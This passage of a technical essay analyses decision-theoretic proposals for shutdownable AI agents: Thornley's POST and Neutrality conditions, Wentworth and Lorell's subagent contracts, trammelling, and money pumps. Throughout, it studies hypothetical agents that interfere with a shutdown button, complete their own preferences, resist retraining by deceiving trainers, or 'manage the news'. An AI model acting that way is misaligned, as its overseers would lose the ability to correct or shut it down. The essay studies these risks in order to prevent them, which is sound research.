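Petersen agrees that DSM wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and says that the agent's restraint has to come from Thornley's other conditions. For Petersen, the permitted options matter earlier in the argument. If the agent's preferences permitted only A, it would want to shift probability from B to A. If they permit both, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them. *Timestep Dominance*, the forerunner of Neutrality in Thornley's earlier account, relies on this lack of concern about when shutdown comes.

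Wentworth then put the issue in terms of *revealed preferences*, the preferences an observer could infer from an agent's behaviour. People want the agent to spend resources on getting better outcomes both when the button is unpressed and when it is pressed, but not on moving from one situation to the other. No complete preferences fit this pattern, for the same reason that no utility function fits the ice cream customer. A shutdownable agent must therefore have a gap in its revealed preferences, whatever preferences its designers wrote into its decision rule. For Wentworth, the crux is whether a capable agent that follows DSM would keep such a gap. He later said he was reasonably optimistic about solving the problem, but warned that a new decision rule wouldn't automatically solve it.

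Petersen replies that a single choice reveals very little. If the agent picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B, it might pick A+ the next time. To find out whether it has a gap, he suggests comparing its behaviour across two menus:

| Menu | An agent with gaps may pick | An agent indifferent between A+ and B may pick |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | B+ |

The two agents behave alike with the first menu. But the indifferent agent prefers B+ to B and ranks B equal to A+, so it must prefer B+ to A+. The agent with gaps will sometimes pick A+ from the second menu, so no complete preferences are compatible with what it may do with both menus.

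This test depends on having the right menus. Bradley notes that a gap looks different from indifference only if there is some third option that the agent prefers to one of the pair but not to the other. Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro's *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (2025) considers observers who can't choose the menus. Without completeness, testing whether someone's choices fit the theory becomes computationally hard for them. Developers can choose the menus when they test an agent, but once they deploy it, they will mostly have to take whatever menus arise.

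A commenter asked Petersen for a single decision tree in which no agent with complete preferences would behave the same way. His answer can be illustrated with ice cream. Suppose the customer prefers pistachio with a wafer to plain pistachio, and has a gap between every kind of pistachio and every kind of mint. She chooses first between plain mint and pistachio with a wafer, then between mint choc chip and plain pistachio, and she keeps both ice creams she chooses.

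| First choice | Second choice | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mint | Mint choc chip | Yes |
| Plain mint | Plain pistachio | No |
| Pistachio with a wafer | Mint choc chip | Yes |
| Pistachio with a wafer | Plain pistachio | Yes |

Plain mint with plain pistachio is unacceptable because she could have had a better version of each. A customer with a complete ranking of ice creams could not be equally happy with the other three pairs. Two of those pairs differ only in whether she gets plain mint or pistachio with a wafer, so she would have to be indifferent between those two ice creams. For the same reason, she would have to be indifferent between mint choc chip and plain pistachio. But mint choc chip is better than plain mint, and pistachio with a wafer is better than plain pistachio, so her ranking would be circular.

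This example assumes that her opinion of one ice cream doesn't depend on what the other one is. If she can rank pairs directly, she can put the three acceptable pairs in joint first place. The commenter similarly replied that if we can always explain an agent's behaviour afterwards by attributing complete preferences to it, we could just build an agent that has those preferences. Thornley concedes that in any one decision tree, an agent that avoids dominated results acts as if it were indifferent between all the undominated results and preferred them to everything else.

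Wentworth therefore seems right about a single tree, and Petersen seems right that the resemblance fails when we compare several. The comparison matters more for shutdown, because a deployed agent will have only one history, but its safety depends on what it would do if given various chances to interfere with the button, most of which it will never get. Even so, Petersen's test detects arbitrary choice, while Wentworth wants to know whether the agent would give something up to change the odds. Petersen said at the time that he hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent satisfying both DSM and Timestep Dominance would behave.

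### Leaving A by way of B

Another commenter raised a difficulty about the sweetening pump. An agent that foresees the offer of A+ either takes B first or passes up a sure gain. If it takes B, the prospect of a later offer has made it choose reliably between two options it supposedly can't compare. Suppose the button is unpressed in A and A+ and pressed in B. The agent will then sometimes "act in order to influence whether the button is pressed", which is what the gaps were meant to prevent. The commenter imagines an agent that arranges to reactivate itself when conditions are better, then goes inactive to escape detection.

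Petersen answered that DSM lets the agent end up with either A+ or B, so the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The commenter correctly replied that the agent still has no choice about the first step. DSM constrains only where the agent ends up.

How much this matters depends on what A and B represent. Under POST, they are complete lives, so an agent can't finish a two-timestep life and then move to a one-timestep life. At most, it can pass through a situation in which it expects a different lifespan from the one it will have. A neutral agent also won't take a detour that makes it worse off at some lifespan and better off at none.

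But some detours might be worthwhile however long the agent's life turns out to be. Suppose that by disabling its shutdown button for a while, an agent can reach a machine that makes one extra paperclip whether its life is short or long. Neutrality then requires it to disable the button. This is another exception to the premise that resisting shutdown is costly, so it isn't specific to DSM. It is more worrying than the factory built on top of the button, because moving the button or adding another wouldn't help if the agent had to disable every button to reach the machine.

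### What trammelling can and can't change

Thornley grants that an agent has to be trammelled, in Wentworth's sense, to avoid losses, but he doesn't think this would make it resist shutdown. Trammelling can make an agent behave as if a preferential gap were a preference, but it can't overturn a preference the agent already has. Timestep Dominance and Neutrality both make the agent prefer some way of allowing shutdown to any costly way of resisting it, and trammelling would leave that preference in place.

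Neutrality depends on the agent's gaps between lives of different lengths, so trammelling might still undermine it indirectly by closing one of those gaps. Thornley considers this possibility in the earlier paperclip case, where resisting shutdown leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip at each length but makes the longer life much more likely. For trammelling to make the agent resist, it would have to start acting as if it preferred 2 paperclips in the longer life to 1 in the shorter one.

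Past choices could have that effect only if the agent first chose between those two lives as certainties, and later chose between allowing and resisting shutdown. At the first choice, it would have given zero probability to a two-timestep life with 3 paperclips, a possible result of allowing shutdown, but at the second it would have to give that life a positive probability. Standard updating rules this out, so Thornley doesn't expect a competent agent to face the two choices in that order. He described this as new thinking and wasn't yet confident about it. He also points out that an agent that reliably picks B over A− might still be unwilling to pay for a better chance of B, in which case trammelling would be even less of a threat.

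Thornley's main point seems right wherever Neutrality settles the choice. DSM never requires an agent to act against a preference, so the agent's history can't lead it to resist shutdown in a way that is worse at some trajectory length and better at none. His argument about updating is less secure, because a trained network may not update like an ideal reasoner.

Where Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, trammelling can make an agent certain to resist shutdown when it would otherwise have been free to allow it. Take the earlier lotteries P (5 paperclips at either length), P− (4 at either length) and Q (3 in a short life, 9 in a long one), and suppose that Q involves resisting shutdown and the other two involve allowing it. With only Q and P− available, an agent that has no relevant history and satisfies only Neutrality may pick either. But if it has already turned down P for Q, and then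 gets a last chance to switch to P−, DSM requires it to stay with Q. This can happen only if resisting has some compensating advantage, here the 9 paperclips in a long life, so Thornley's premise about cost must already be false.

In the current version of the proposal, Thornley aims for Neutrality+. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ gives Q the highest score of the three, so it picks Q whatever it has turned down before. That is no safer in this example, but trammelling doesn't cause the choice. Such an agent has few ties for its past choices to break, so trammelling is mainly a problem for agents that satisfy Neutrality and nothing stronger.

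All of these replies assume that the agent keeps its original preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that it would have a reason to change them, because an agent with preferential gaps can sometimes do better by committing in advance to act on more complete preferences.

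## Would the agent choose to complete its own preferences?

Wentworth used to think that preferential gaps were harmless. In an earlier essay, he modelled an agent with gaps as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. Such a committee never accepts a loss, so it seemed impossible to exploit, even though no single utility function describes what it does. He had financial markets in mind, since their many traders seem to work this way. Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. If the subagents agree to waive some of their vetoes, the committee can become a utility maximiser. Wentworth left the idea alone for more than a year, until Thornley entered a competition with a plan to use incomplete preferences for the shutdown problem. Wentworth and Lorell then set out the argument in *Why Not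 Subagents?*, as an intuitive sketch that they hoped someone else would make rigorous.

### Two people and one pizza

Wentworth and Lorell's example is about themselves, John and David, sharing a pizza.

| Rank | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sausage | sausage |
| 2 | pepperoni | anchovy |
| 3 | mushroom | pepperoni |
| 4 | anchovy | mushroom |
| 5 | cheese | cheese |

John and David get a few chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would be happier with the result.

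So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

Whether this helps both of them depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and get at most one offer. If they start with mushroom, they have a 40% chance of being offered anchovy. If they start with anchovy, they have an 80% chance of being offered pepperoni.

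| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both give up their vetoes | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| John gives up his, and David tosses a coin | 30% | 50% | 20% |

If both give up their vetoes, the chance of anchovy falls by 20 points, and David may not think the extra pepperoni makes up for that. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. As soon as they sign it, a coin toss decides whether David has given up his veto. The chance of anchovy then stays at 50%, and the only change is that 20 points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Both gain, however strongly David feels about anchovy.

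They can always find a suitable probability, provided that each offer has some chance of coming. John gives up his veto with probability *q*, and David gives up his with probability *r*. Raising *q* makes anchovy more common, and raising *r* makes it less common. If anchovy is rarer than it was without a contract when both are at 1, as in the example, they keep *q* at 1 and lower *r*. When *r* is 0, anchovy is more common than it was without a contract (70% in the example). The chance of anchovy changes continuously with *r*, so by the intermediate value theorem some value in between restores the original figure. If anchovy is instead too common when both are at 1, they keep *r* at 1 and lower *q*.

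The pair ends up with no preferential gaps, whichever way the coin lands. If David keeps his veto, the pair still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, but it now prefers both to mushroom. It also prefers sausage to both and both to cheese, so no other topping distinguishes this lack of preference from indifference.

### From pizza to incomplete preferences in general

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if there are three options, such as mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, where the agent prefers the second to the first but has no preference between the third and either of them. This pattern defines a preferential gap. They claim that any agent with strongly incomplete preferences can randomly complete them in a way that moves some probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one, and that any agent whose preferences aren't strongly incomplete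 is already a utility maximiser.

The contract establishes the first half. For the second, we put each option in its own group, then merge two groups whenever the agent has no preference between any member of one and any member of the other. When no more groups can merge, the agent has at least one preference between members of any two remaining groups. Suppose the agent prefers *x* in one group to *y* in another, and *z* is another member of *x*'s group. The agent has no preference between *z* and *x*. If it had none between *z* and *y* either, the three options would make its preferences strongly incomplete. So it must have a preference between *z* and *y*. It can't prefer *y* to *z*, because it would then prefer *x* to *z*. Repeating this step shows that the agent prefers everything in *x*'s group to everything in *y*'s. We can then number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers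 as utilities.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. An agent that has them can do better by its original preferences if it commits to more complete ones, and only a utility maximiser cannot improve in this way.

One commenter doubted that the randomised contract removes every missed gain. Suppose offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni come three times as often as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy. To keep the overall chance of anchovy unchanged, the pair accepts the pepperoni offers with probability one third and always accepts the anchovy offers. If each offer comes exactly once, with the anchovy offer first, a pair that starts with mushroom still misses pepperoni two thirds of the time. Wentworth replied that the contract only has to be an improvement, not the best one available, because any improvement shows that the original preferences missed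 a possible gain.

### What the contract assumes

When John and David trade, they consider only whether the new pizza is better than the one they have, but the contract they sign depends on a forecast of all the offers to come. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this mismatch and suggest two possible explanations. A designer, or a process like evolution or training, might have set the preferences in advance. Or the subagents could also look ahead when they trade, and judge each pizza by what it is likely to lead to.

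The second option makes the contract more complicated. If the town is full of vegetarians who want to swap their sausage pizza for mushroom, John and David should be keen to get mushroom, although neither likes it much. But mushroom becomes less valuable to them as they run out of time to trade, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. So the contract couldn't just give a fixed ranking of toppings. It would have to specify how their choices should depend on the time left and what they learn.

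Thornley draws a different lesson from the example of the vegetarians, because a short-sighted agent with complete preferences would also gain by committing in advance to trade down to mushroom. He suspects that the argument is mainly about how commitments help agents that can't look ahead, and only incidentally about preferential gaps.

He also argued that the contract works only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent is equally likely to face either of two sweetening pumps, both of which start with a choice between A and B. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, so A is the dominated result. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, so B is the dominated result. The agent will get a dominated result half the time, and committing to A or to B at the first step doesn't change that.

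This is correct, but Wentworth and Lorell judge a commitment by how it shifts probability between outcomes, and by that standard a different commitment does help. The agent can keep tossing a coin at the first step and commit to accepting whatever sweetened option it is offered at the second.

| Policy | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at both steps | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
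| Toss a coin, then accept the sweetened option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

An agent that was indifferent between A and B might follow the second policy. So the argument is stronger for short-sighted agents than Thornley's example suggests.

The contract also requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no odds that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell point out, however, that people who disagree can make other deals, such as bets and insurance. A single agent with one set of beliefs doesn't have this problem.

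### Irreversible steps and failed bargains

Another commenter objected that the contract relies on trades that John and David can reverse. Suppose each would rather live than die, and neither would give up his life for the other. John would rather be free than in prison, and David has no objection. If David is dead and John is in prison, the pair would prefer John to be free. In the pizza example, they got from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. The corresponding route here goes through an outcome in which David is alive and John is dead, so it would require bringing both of them back to life, which nobody can do.

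A third participant pointed out that an irreversible step is a trade with zero probability. Wentworth agreed that this blocks the main argument. He thought a weaker version still holds, in which the pair completes its preferences by adding a preference about a choice it will never be offered, and is indifferent between adding it and not. He also expected zero-probability trades to matter less in a large world with many opportunities than in a small decision tree.

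Bargaining may also fail. If two people are stranded on an island and a rescue boat has room for only one, neither is likely to sign a contract that sends the other home. Contracts can also be expensive to draw up. And by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics, people who keep their valuations private can't always reach an efficient trade, even when both would gain from one. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a system could keep dominated preferences if bargaining broke down. They also challenge economists by arguing that if most real markets can't be summarised by a single utility maximiser, as economists generally think, then whoever arranges the missing contracts should be able to take a share of the gains.

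These objections apply better to markets than to a single agent, which has no private information to hide from itself. As another commenter noted, the committee describes how an agent with gaps behaves, and need not correspond to separate parts inside it. But if there are no such parts, there is also nobody to propose a contract, so the agent as a whole has to see something to gain.

### What a planner stands to gain

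Thornley mainly replies that an agent that plans ahead already has everything the contract could give it. Like Petersen, he blames the loss on the short-sighted veto rule, which is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. Wentworth's later essay, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, keeps the veto idea, whereas Thornley's agents choose at random when they lack a preference.

Switching from vetoes to coin tosses isn't enough by itself. In the sweetening pump, the coin-tosser would do better to commit to always taking B and then accepting A+ three times in four. It would end up with B as often as before, but would get A+ in place of A. One commenter proposed charging the agent a fee for the chance to commit this way, but withdrew the idea after concluding that the Caprice Rule never lets the agent end up with A. That conclusion is correct for this pump, so an agent that follows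 the rule has no reason to pay for the commitment.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that an agent would strictly prefer to following his rule. If the tree contains no chance events, there is no such commitment for a POST-agent that can compare all lives of the same length, because every life it might end up with under the rule is already the best available of its length.

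Chance events can give the agent a reason to complete its preferences. In the earlier case, the agent can keep A (5 paperclips in one timestep) or swap it for B (7 in two timesteps). If it takes B, there is a 50% chance that it will later be offered A+ (6 in one timestep) in exchange. The Caprice Rule permits three plans: keep A, take B and refuse A+, or take B and accept A+ if it is offered. Suppose the agent picks one of these plans at random, with equal odds.

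| Policy | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of the three plans at random | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Always take B, and accept A+ if it comes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The chance of B is the same in both rows, but the second row replaces A with A+, so before choosing a plan, the agent should prefer to commit to the second policy. Each of the three plans is acceptable, but the first policy is an unacceptable way to choose between them. Thornley's reply therefore needs to be amended so that the agent treats its own random choice as part of the plan and rejects a way of randomising if another policy would do better at the same odds. The agent can do this without ranking A against B.

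A short-sighted agent, by contrast, would gain from the contract but doesn't notice what it is missing, so it has no motive to change. Thornley concludes that neither kind of agent will complete its preferences to avoid exploitation. Something else, most likely the training process, might still look ahead on a short-sighted agent's behalf and complete its preferences.

### The contract with a shutdown button

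In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth replaces the toppings with outcomes in which people do or don't press the button. The agent prefers one unpressed outcome to another, and has a preferential gap between each of them and a pressed outcome. It commits to causing a press in some cases that would otherwise end in the worse unpressed outcome, and to preventing a press in some cases where the button would otherwise be pressed. If it chooses the right probabilities, the overall chance of a press stays the same while its unpressed outcomes improve.

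One reader asked why this would be bad if the chance of the button being pressed doesn't change. The reply was that people want to choose when it gets pressed. An agent that presses it when they don't want it pressed, and prevents a press when they do, takes that choice away from them.

Another commenter gave numbers for such a trade, to which this example adds paperclips. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a long life with 6 paperclips, a 40% chance of a long life with 4, and a 50% chance of a short life with 7. By interfering with the button, it can swap the first two probabilities without changing the third. Its average number of paperclips in a long life then rises from 4.4 to 5.6.

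If the agent loses nothing by interfering, Neutrality requires it to interfere, because it does better in a long life and no worse in a short one. Thornley's defence is that the agent always loses something by interfering. Suppose it loses half a paperclip, however long it lives. The long-life average is then 5.1, which is still an improvement, but the short life yields only 6.5, so Neutrality no longer determines whether the agent should interfere.

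The commenter wasn't reassured, since an agent that isn't required to interfere may still do so. The refusal also seemed too strict to expect from a learned system. A person with no preference between two options would surely pay a dollar in one case to gain a billion in the other. Under Neutrality+, the POST-agent reasons similarly. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, giving up half a paperclip to interfere scores 11.6, while leaving the button alone scores 11.4. The agent would interfere if it had to sacrifice less than 0.6 of a paperclip.

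So a loss has to be large enough to outweigh the gain. But this agent hasn't closed any gap between long lives and short ones. It interferes because it compares lotteries separately for each length of life, and moving its good prospects into the long lives improves the comparison. Completing its preferences and interfering with the button are separate dangers, although Wentworth's example combines them.

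### An agent with no reason to object

Even if Thornley is right that a planner has no reason to complete its preferences, it might also have no reason to keep them incomplete. Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent was indifferent between its original preferences and the completed ones.

Thornley had already raised this in his competition entry. Agents usually have a motive to protect their preferences. An agent that prefers *x* to *y* will not want to become one that prefers *y* to *x*, because its later self would choose *y* when it could have had *x*. But suppose an agent has a gap between *x* and *y*, and someone offers to give it a preference for *x*. Its later self would choose *x*, and the present agent prefers no available option to *x*, so it has no obvious reason to refuse. Thornley called this a serious limitation and wasn't sure he could overcome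 it.

Another commenter suspected that agents with gaps are only a small step away from utility maximisers, because they lack only a function for breaking ties. In the commenter's view, the choice of function would hardly matter, since the agent was already close to indifferent. That may be true of small gaps, but the choice matters for a POST-agent, because it could decide whether the agent resists shutdown or seeks it. It is harder to dismiss the commenter's other point, that developers have to leave such a function out and the agent must never add one or drift into having one.

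### Ways to keep the gaps open

Thornley mentions an argument from Timothy Luke Williamson, a decision theorist at Columbia University, that agents will often prefer to keep their gaps, because filling one may lead them to choose between *other* options in ways that look bad by their current preferences. Thornley had heard only a quick version, which didn't convince him.

The paperclip case from earlier in the proposal supports an argument of this kind. If the agent filled its gaps by ranking all lives by their total paperclips, it would give up a paperclip to resist shutdown. But the agent with gaps prefers to allow shutdown, so if it knows that it will face this choice, it has a good reason not to fill its gaps this way.

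It could instead fill a gap in a way that affects only its choices between lives that are certain to follow, not its choices between lotteries. The present agent might not object to that. But on Thornley's account, a deployed agent only ever chooses between lotteries, so this change wouldn't make it resist shutdown. The changes that endanger shutdown are therefore often ones that a neutral agent has reason to refuse, which makes the limitation less serious than it looks when we consider only *x* and *y*.

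Thornley's second suggestion is to train the agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences. If developers penalised it for changing its preferences in a wide enough range of environments, it might learn a general aversion to changing them. He wouldn't want to rely on this. It could also make the agent harder to retrain when it behaves badly, which the POST-Agents Proposal needs people to be able to do. An agent that values its current preferences has a motive to prevent retraining, perhaps by deceiving its trainers. Thornley thinks the gaps would reduce this danger. Still, an agent that doesn't mind having its gaps filled also doesn't mind its developers adjusting them, and developers may want to keep that indifference.

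A third obstacle is the difficulty of self-modification. In his 2025 paper, Thornley argues that artificial agents will probably find that changing their own preferences takes a lot of effort and resources, and that people can make it harder. He adds that a neutral agent would use the method that takes the fewest resources, which would probably be easy to notice. He is discussing a different kind of money pump, but his points apply more strongly here, because even a small amount of effort would deter an agent that has nothing to gain from completing its preferences, whereas an agent that expects a gain would weigh the effort against it. This obstacle won't prevent changes that happen by accident or for which somebody else supplies the effort and resources.

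Thornley also argues there that POST is "maintainable", but he relies on resolute choice, which removes a reason for the agent to change its preferences but doesn't give it a reason to keep them.

The argument from the paperclip case gives the agent a reason not to change its preferences, but only if the agent is sure it will face the choice between allowing and resisting shutdown. If it is unsure, Neutrality can favour changing them, because a neutral agent's preferences violate the Independence axiom.

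## A second source of exploitation: neutrality conflicts with the Independence axiom

The exploitation arguments so far all rely on preferential gaps. Thornley argues that a deployed agent would have no gaps between the options it faces if it satisfies Neutrality+. But the way such an agent evaluates lotteries exposes it to a different kind of money pump, which also works on agents with complete preferences.

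### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good as the other at every length of life. Many ordinary choices don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent wants to add money to its user's bank account. It can take $1 now, or invest and make $3 at the next timestep unless people shut it down first, which has a 1% chance of happening. Taking the dollar is better only if people shut the agent down first. Neutrality therefore allows either option, although any sensible user would want the agent to invest.

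Under Neutrality+, the agent works out each option's expected utility given each possible length of its life, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. The probabilities of the lengths don't enter the calculation, so the agent acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes. It can still have accurate beliefs about its influence over shutdown, because those beliefs don't affect the total.

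Adding utilities across lengths requires a common scale. Thornley sets one with a method he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Developers train the agent to be indifferent between two gambles on a fair coin. One gamble gives $1 in a short life or nothing in a long one, and the other gives nothing in a short life or $1 in a long one. An extra dollar then counts equally at both lengths. Developers could instead choose a scale on which 50 cents in a long life counts as much as a dollar in a short one. The agent would then act as if a short life were half as likely as a long one.

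To see why Neutrality leads to Neutrality+, take the earlier lotteries P (5 paperclips at either length) and Q (3 in a short life, 9 in a long one). Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between them, but we can get from one to the other through two intermediate lotteries, R and S, which give each length an equal chance:

| Lottery | Short life | Long life | Compared with the lottery below |
|---|---|---|---|
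| Q | 3 | 9 | Preferred, by Neutrality |
| R | 3 | 8 | Equally good, by the yardstick |
| S | 5 | 6 | Preferred, by Neutrality |
| P | 5 | 5 | |

By transitivity, the agent prefers Q to P. The same method works whenever one lottery has a higher total than another. We make the lottery with the higher total slightly worse, then move utility from one length to another until it is at least as good as the other lottery at every length. With more than two lengths, the proof also needs a condition about mixtures. If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries that give the same probability to each length, it must stay indifferent when we mix both with the same third lottery.

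An agent that ignores its chances of shutdown can still be careful about other things that could stop it working. Thornley counts the length of a life up to when the agent receives a shutdown signal, so getting hit by a car makes a rubbish-collecting robot's life worse but not shorter. In his example, the robot will receive the signal at the fifth timestep whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units of utility or none, for an average of 2. If it waits a timestep for the road to clear, it collects 3, so it waits.

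### Complete preferences in deployment

Neutrality+ gives every lottery a total, and the agent prefers whichever of two same-length lotteries has the higher total. When the totals are equal, improving either lottery at any length breaks the tie, so the agent is indifferent between them rather than having a preferential gap. If all the agent's options in deployment are same-length lotteries, as Thornley expects of a competent agent, its preferences between them are complete.

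The souring and sweetening pumps and the Precaution Money Pump all require a preferential gap between two options on offer, so none of them would work on this agent. It still has gaps between lives of different lengths, but these affect its choices only indirectly. Developers create the gaps in training, and because of them the agent ignores how probable each length is when it later chooses between lotteries.

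### Where Independence fails

Besides completeness, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms include *Independence*, which concerns pairs of lotteries that share a possible outcome. The first lottery gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise, and the second gives Y with probability *p* and Z otherwise. An agent satisfies Independence if it prefers the first to the second exactly when it prefers X to Y, for any lotteries X, Y and Z and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. If Z comes up, it makes no difference which lottery the agent chose, so the possibility of Z should not affect the choice.

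Many people violate the axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each option. This person dislikes the risk of ending up with nothing, which she can't avoid in the second pair.

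A neutral agent violates Independence for a different reason. In Thornley's counterexample, which we can read in dollars, the lotteries are as follows:

| Lottery | Life of one timestep | Life of two timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 (probability 0.8) | $1, then $5 (probability 0.2) |
| Y | $1 (probability 0.2) | nothing, then $5 (probability 0.8) |
| Z | (probability 0) | $1, then nothing (probability 1) |

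Suppose the agent gets X if it allows shutdown and Y if it resists. X and Y are equally good in a short life, but in a long life X gives $6 and Y gives $5. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to choose X.

Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether the agent gets Z. On heads it does, and on tails it gets whichever of X and Y it has planned for. If it plans for X, it has a 60% chance of a long life, made up of a 50% chance of Z's $1 and a 10% chance of $6. A long life is then worth $1.83 on average. If it plans for Y, it has a 90% chance of a long life, made up of a 50% chance of $1 and a 40% chance of $5, and the average is $2.78. A short life gives $1 under both plans, so Neutrality requires the agent to plan for Y. (Z rules out a short life, which a competent agent never does on Thornley's account, but giving it a tiny chance of one would barely change these figures.)

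The possibility of Z lowers the average for long lives, and resisting shutdown on tails raises it by adding more long lives that go well. So before the toss, the agent wants to resist shutdown if the coin lands tails. But once it has landed tails, Z is no longer possible, and the agent prefers to allow shutdown.

### Whether the agent could keep both its gaps and Independence

Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that agents with a rich enough set of gaps face a conflict of this sort. He imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two of either fruit for four of the other. Since she prefers neither trade to what she has, Negative Dominance (one of the conditions behind POSL) rules out her preferring an even chance of the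 two.

Independence leads to the opposite verdict. Suppose the consumer is neutral about risk when only one fruit is at stake, so an even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good to her as no change. The same goes for oranges. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By Independence, an even mixture of the apple gamble and the orange gamble is also as good as no change. It gives four equally likely outcomes: four apples more, four apples fewer, four oranges more and four oranges fewer.
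2. Add four oranges to the outcome in which she loses apples, and four apples to the one in which she loses oranges. The lottery is now better than no change.
3. In two of the outcomes she now gains four oranges, and either loses four apples or keeps the same number. Together these are as good to her as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The other two outcomes are likewise as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
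4. She must therefore prefer an even chance of the two trades to no change, although she prefers neither trade to it.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* extends the result to consumers who dislike risk and to those who will accept some trade-offs between the fruits. Lederman then builds a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence. He admits that the resulting violations of Independence need a new justification, because risk aversion doesn't seem to explain them.

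The proof doesn't carry over to POST-agents, so it doesn't show that their gaps force them to violate Independence. A trade can change the number of both apples and oranges, whereas a life has only one length. An agent could satisfy POST, Negative Dominance and Independence by comparing two lotteries only when they give each length exactly the same probability, and then preferring the one that does at least as well at every length and better at some. But resisting shutdown changes the probabilities of the lengths, so this agent would have no preference between resisting and allowing it, and would sometimes resist. The conflict with Independence comes from Neutrality, which developers can't drop without losing the reason to expect the agent to allow shutdown.

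Negative Dominance can also count against gaps more directly. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Christian Tarsney, Lederman and Dean Spears argue that Negative Dominance, combined with a principle they call Personal Good, conflicts with several forms of incompleteness. But their argument is about which outcomes are better, and a trained agent need not choose the better outcomes.

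### Paying to change plans

Thornley mentions money pumps for agents that violate Independence, but he doesn't construct one for his lotteries. We can construct one by adding two payments of 10 cents, which come out of what the agent makes for its user.

The agent starts with the plan that leads to X if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, someone offers to replace X with Y in that plan for 10 cents. Under Neutrality+, the original plan scores 1 + 1.83 = 2.83 and switching scores 0.90 + 2.68 = 3.58, so the agent pays. If the coin then lands tails, they offer to switch back to X for another 10 cents. Staying with Y now scores 0.90 + 4.90 = 5.80 and going back to X scores 0.80 + 5.80 = 6.60, so the agent pays again. It ends up with X and has lost 20 cents. If the coin lands heads, it gets Z and has lost 10 cents. Either way, it would have done better to refuse both offers.

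This pump requires Neutrality+. Neutrality alone doesn't require the agent to accept either offer, because each payment makes a short life worse. The pump also works only on a short-sighted agent. An agent with foresight knows that it would later pay to switch back, so the first payment would only buy a more expensive version of its current plan. That version is worse at both lengths, so the agent declines.

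The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes a two-payment pump of this kind in general terms and defends agents that violate the axiom. It draws on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and bases each choice only on what is still possible. The essay concludes that an agent can safely violate Independence if it sticks to its plans regardless, or if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them.

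Prediction isn't enough to prevent exploitation, however. Gustafsson's *Independence Money Pump* works because the agent has foresight. In terms of Thornley's lotteries, the agent now starts with its preferred plan, which leads to Y on tails. If it does nothing and the coin lands tails, it will get a free chance to swap Y for X. It can pay 10 cents in advance to cancel that chance.

The agent knows that it would accept the swap, so doing nothing amounts to planning for X, which scores 2.83. Paying to keep Y scores 3.58, so the agent pays, and it would pay up to about 47 cents. It loses the money however the coin lands, and it could have had the same plan for free by turning down the swap.

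This pump is harder to escape than the ones for incomplete preferences. It is forcing, since the agent prefers what it chooses at each step, so the Caprice Rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) have no ties to break. Gustafsson's argument also doesn't assume that rational preferences are complete. The agent has paid 10 cents to make sure that it will resist shutdown if the coin lands tails, and the lost money is a much smaller safety problem than that resistance.

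### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues called this kind of behaviour "managing the news". Their example was an agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button if a coin lands tails. Thornley adapts the example to a neutral agent that makes money for its user. The agent is about to see a coin toss and will make $1 at each of the first two timesteps. On heads, it will run for a third timestep but make nothing more. On tails, it would make another $3 at the third timestep, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first.

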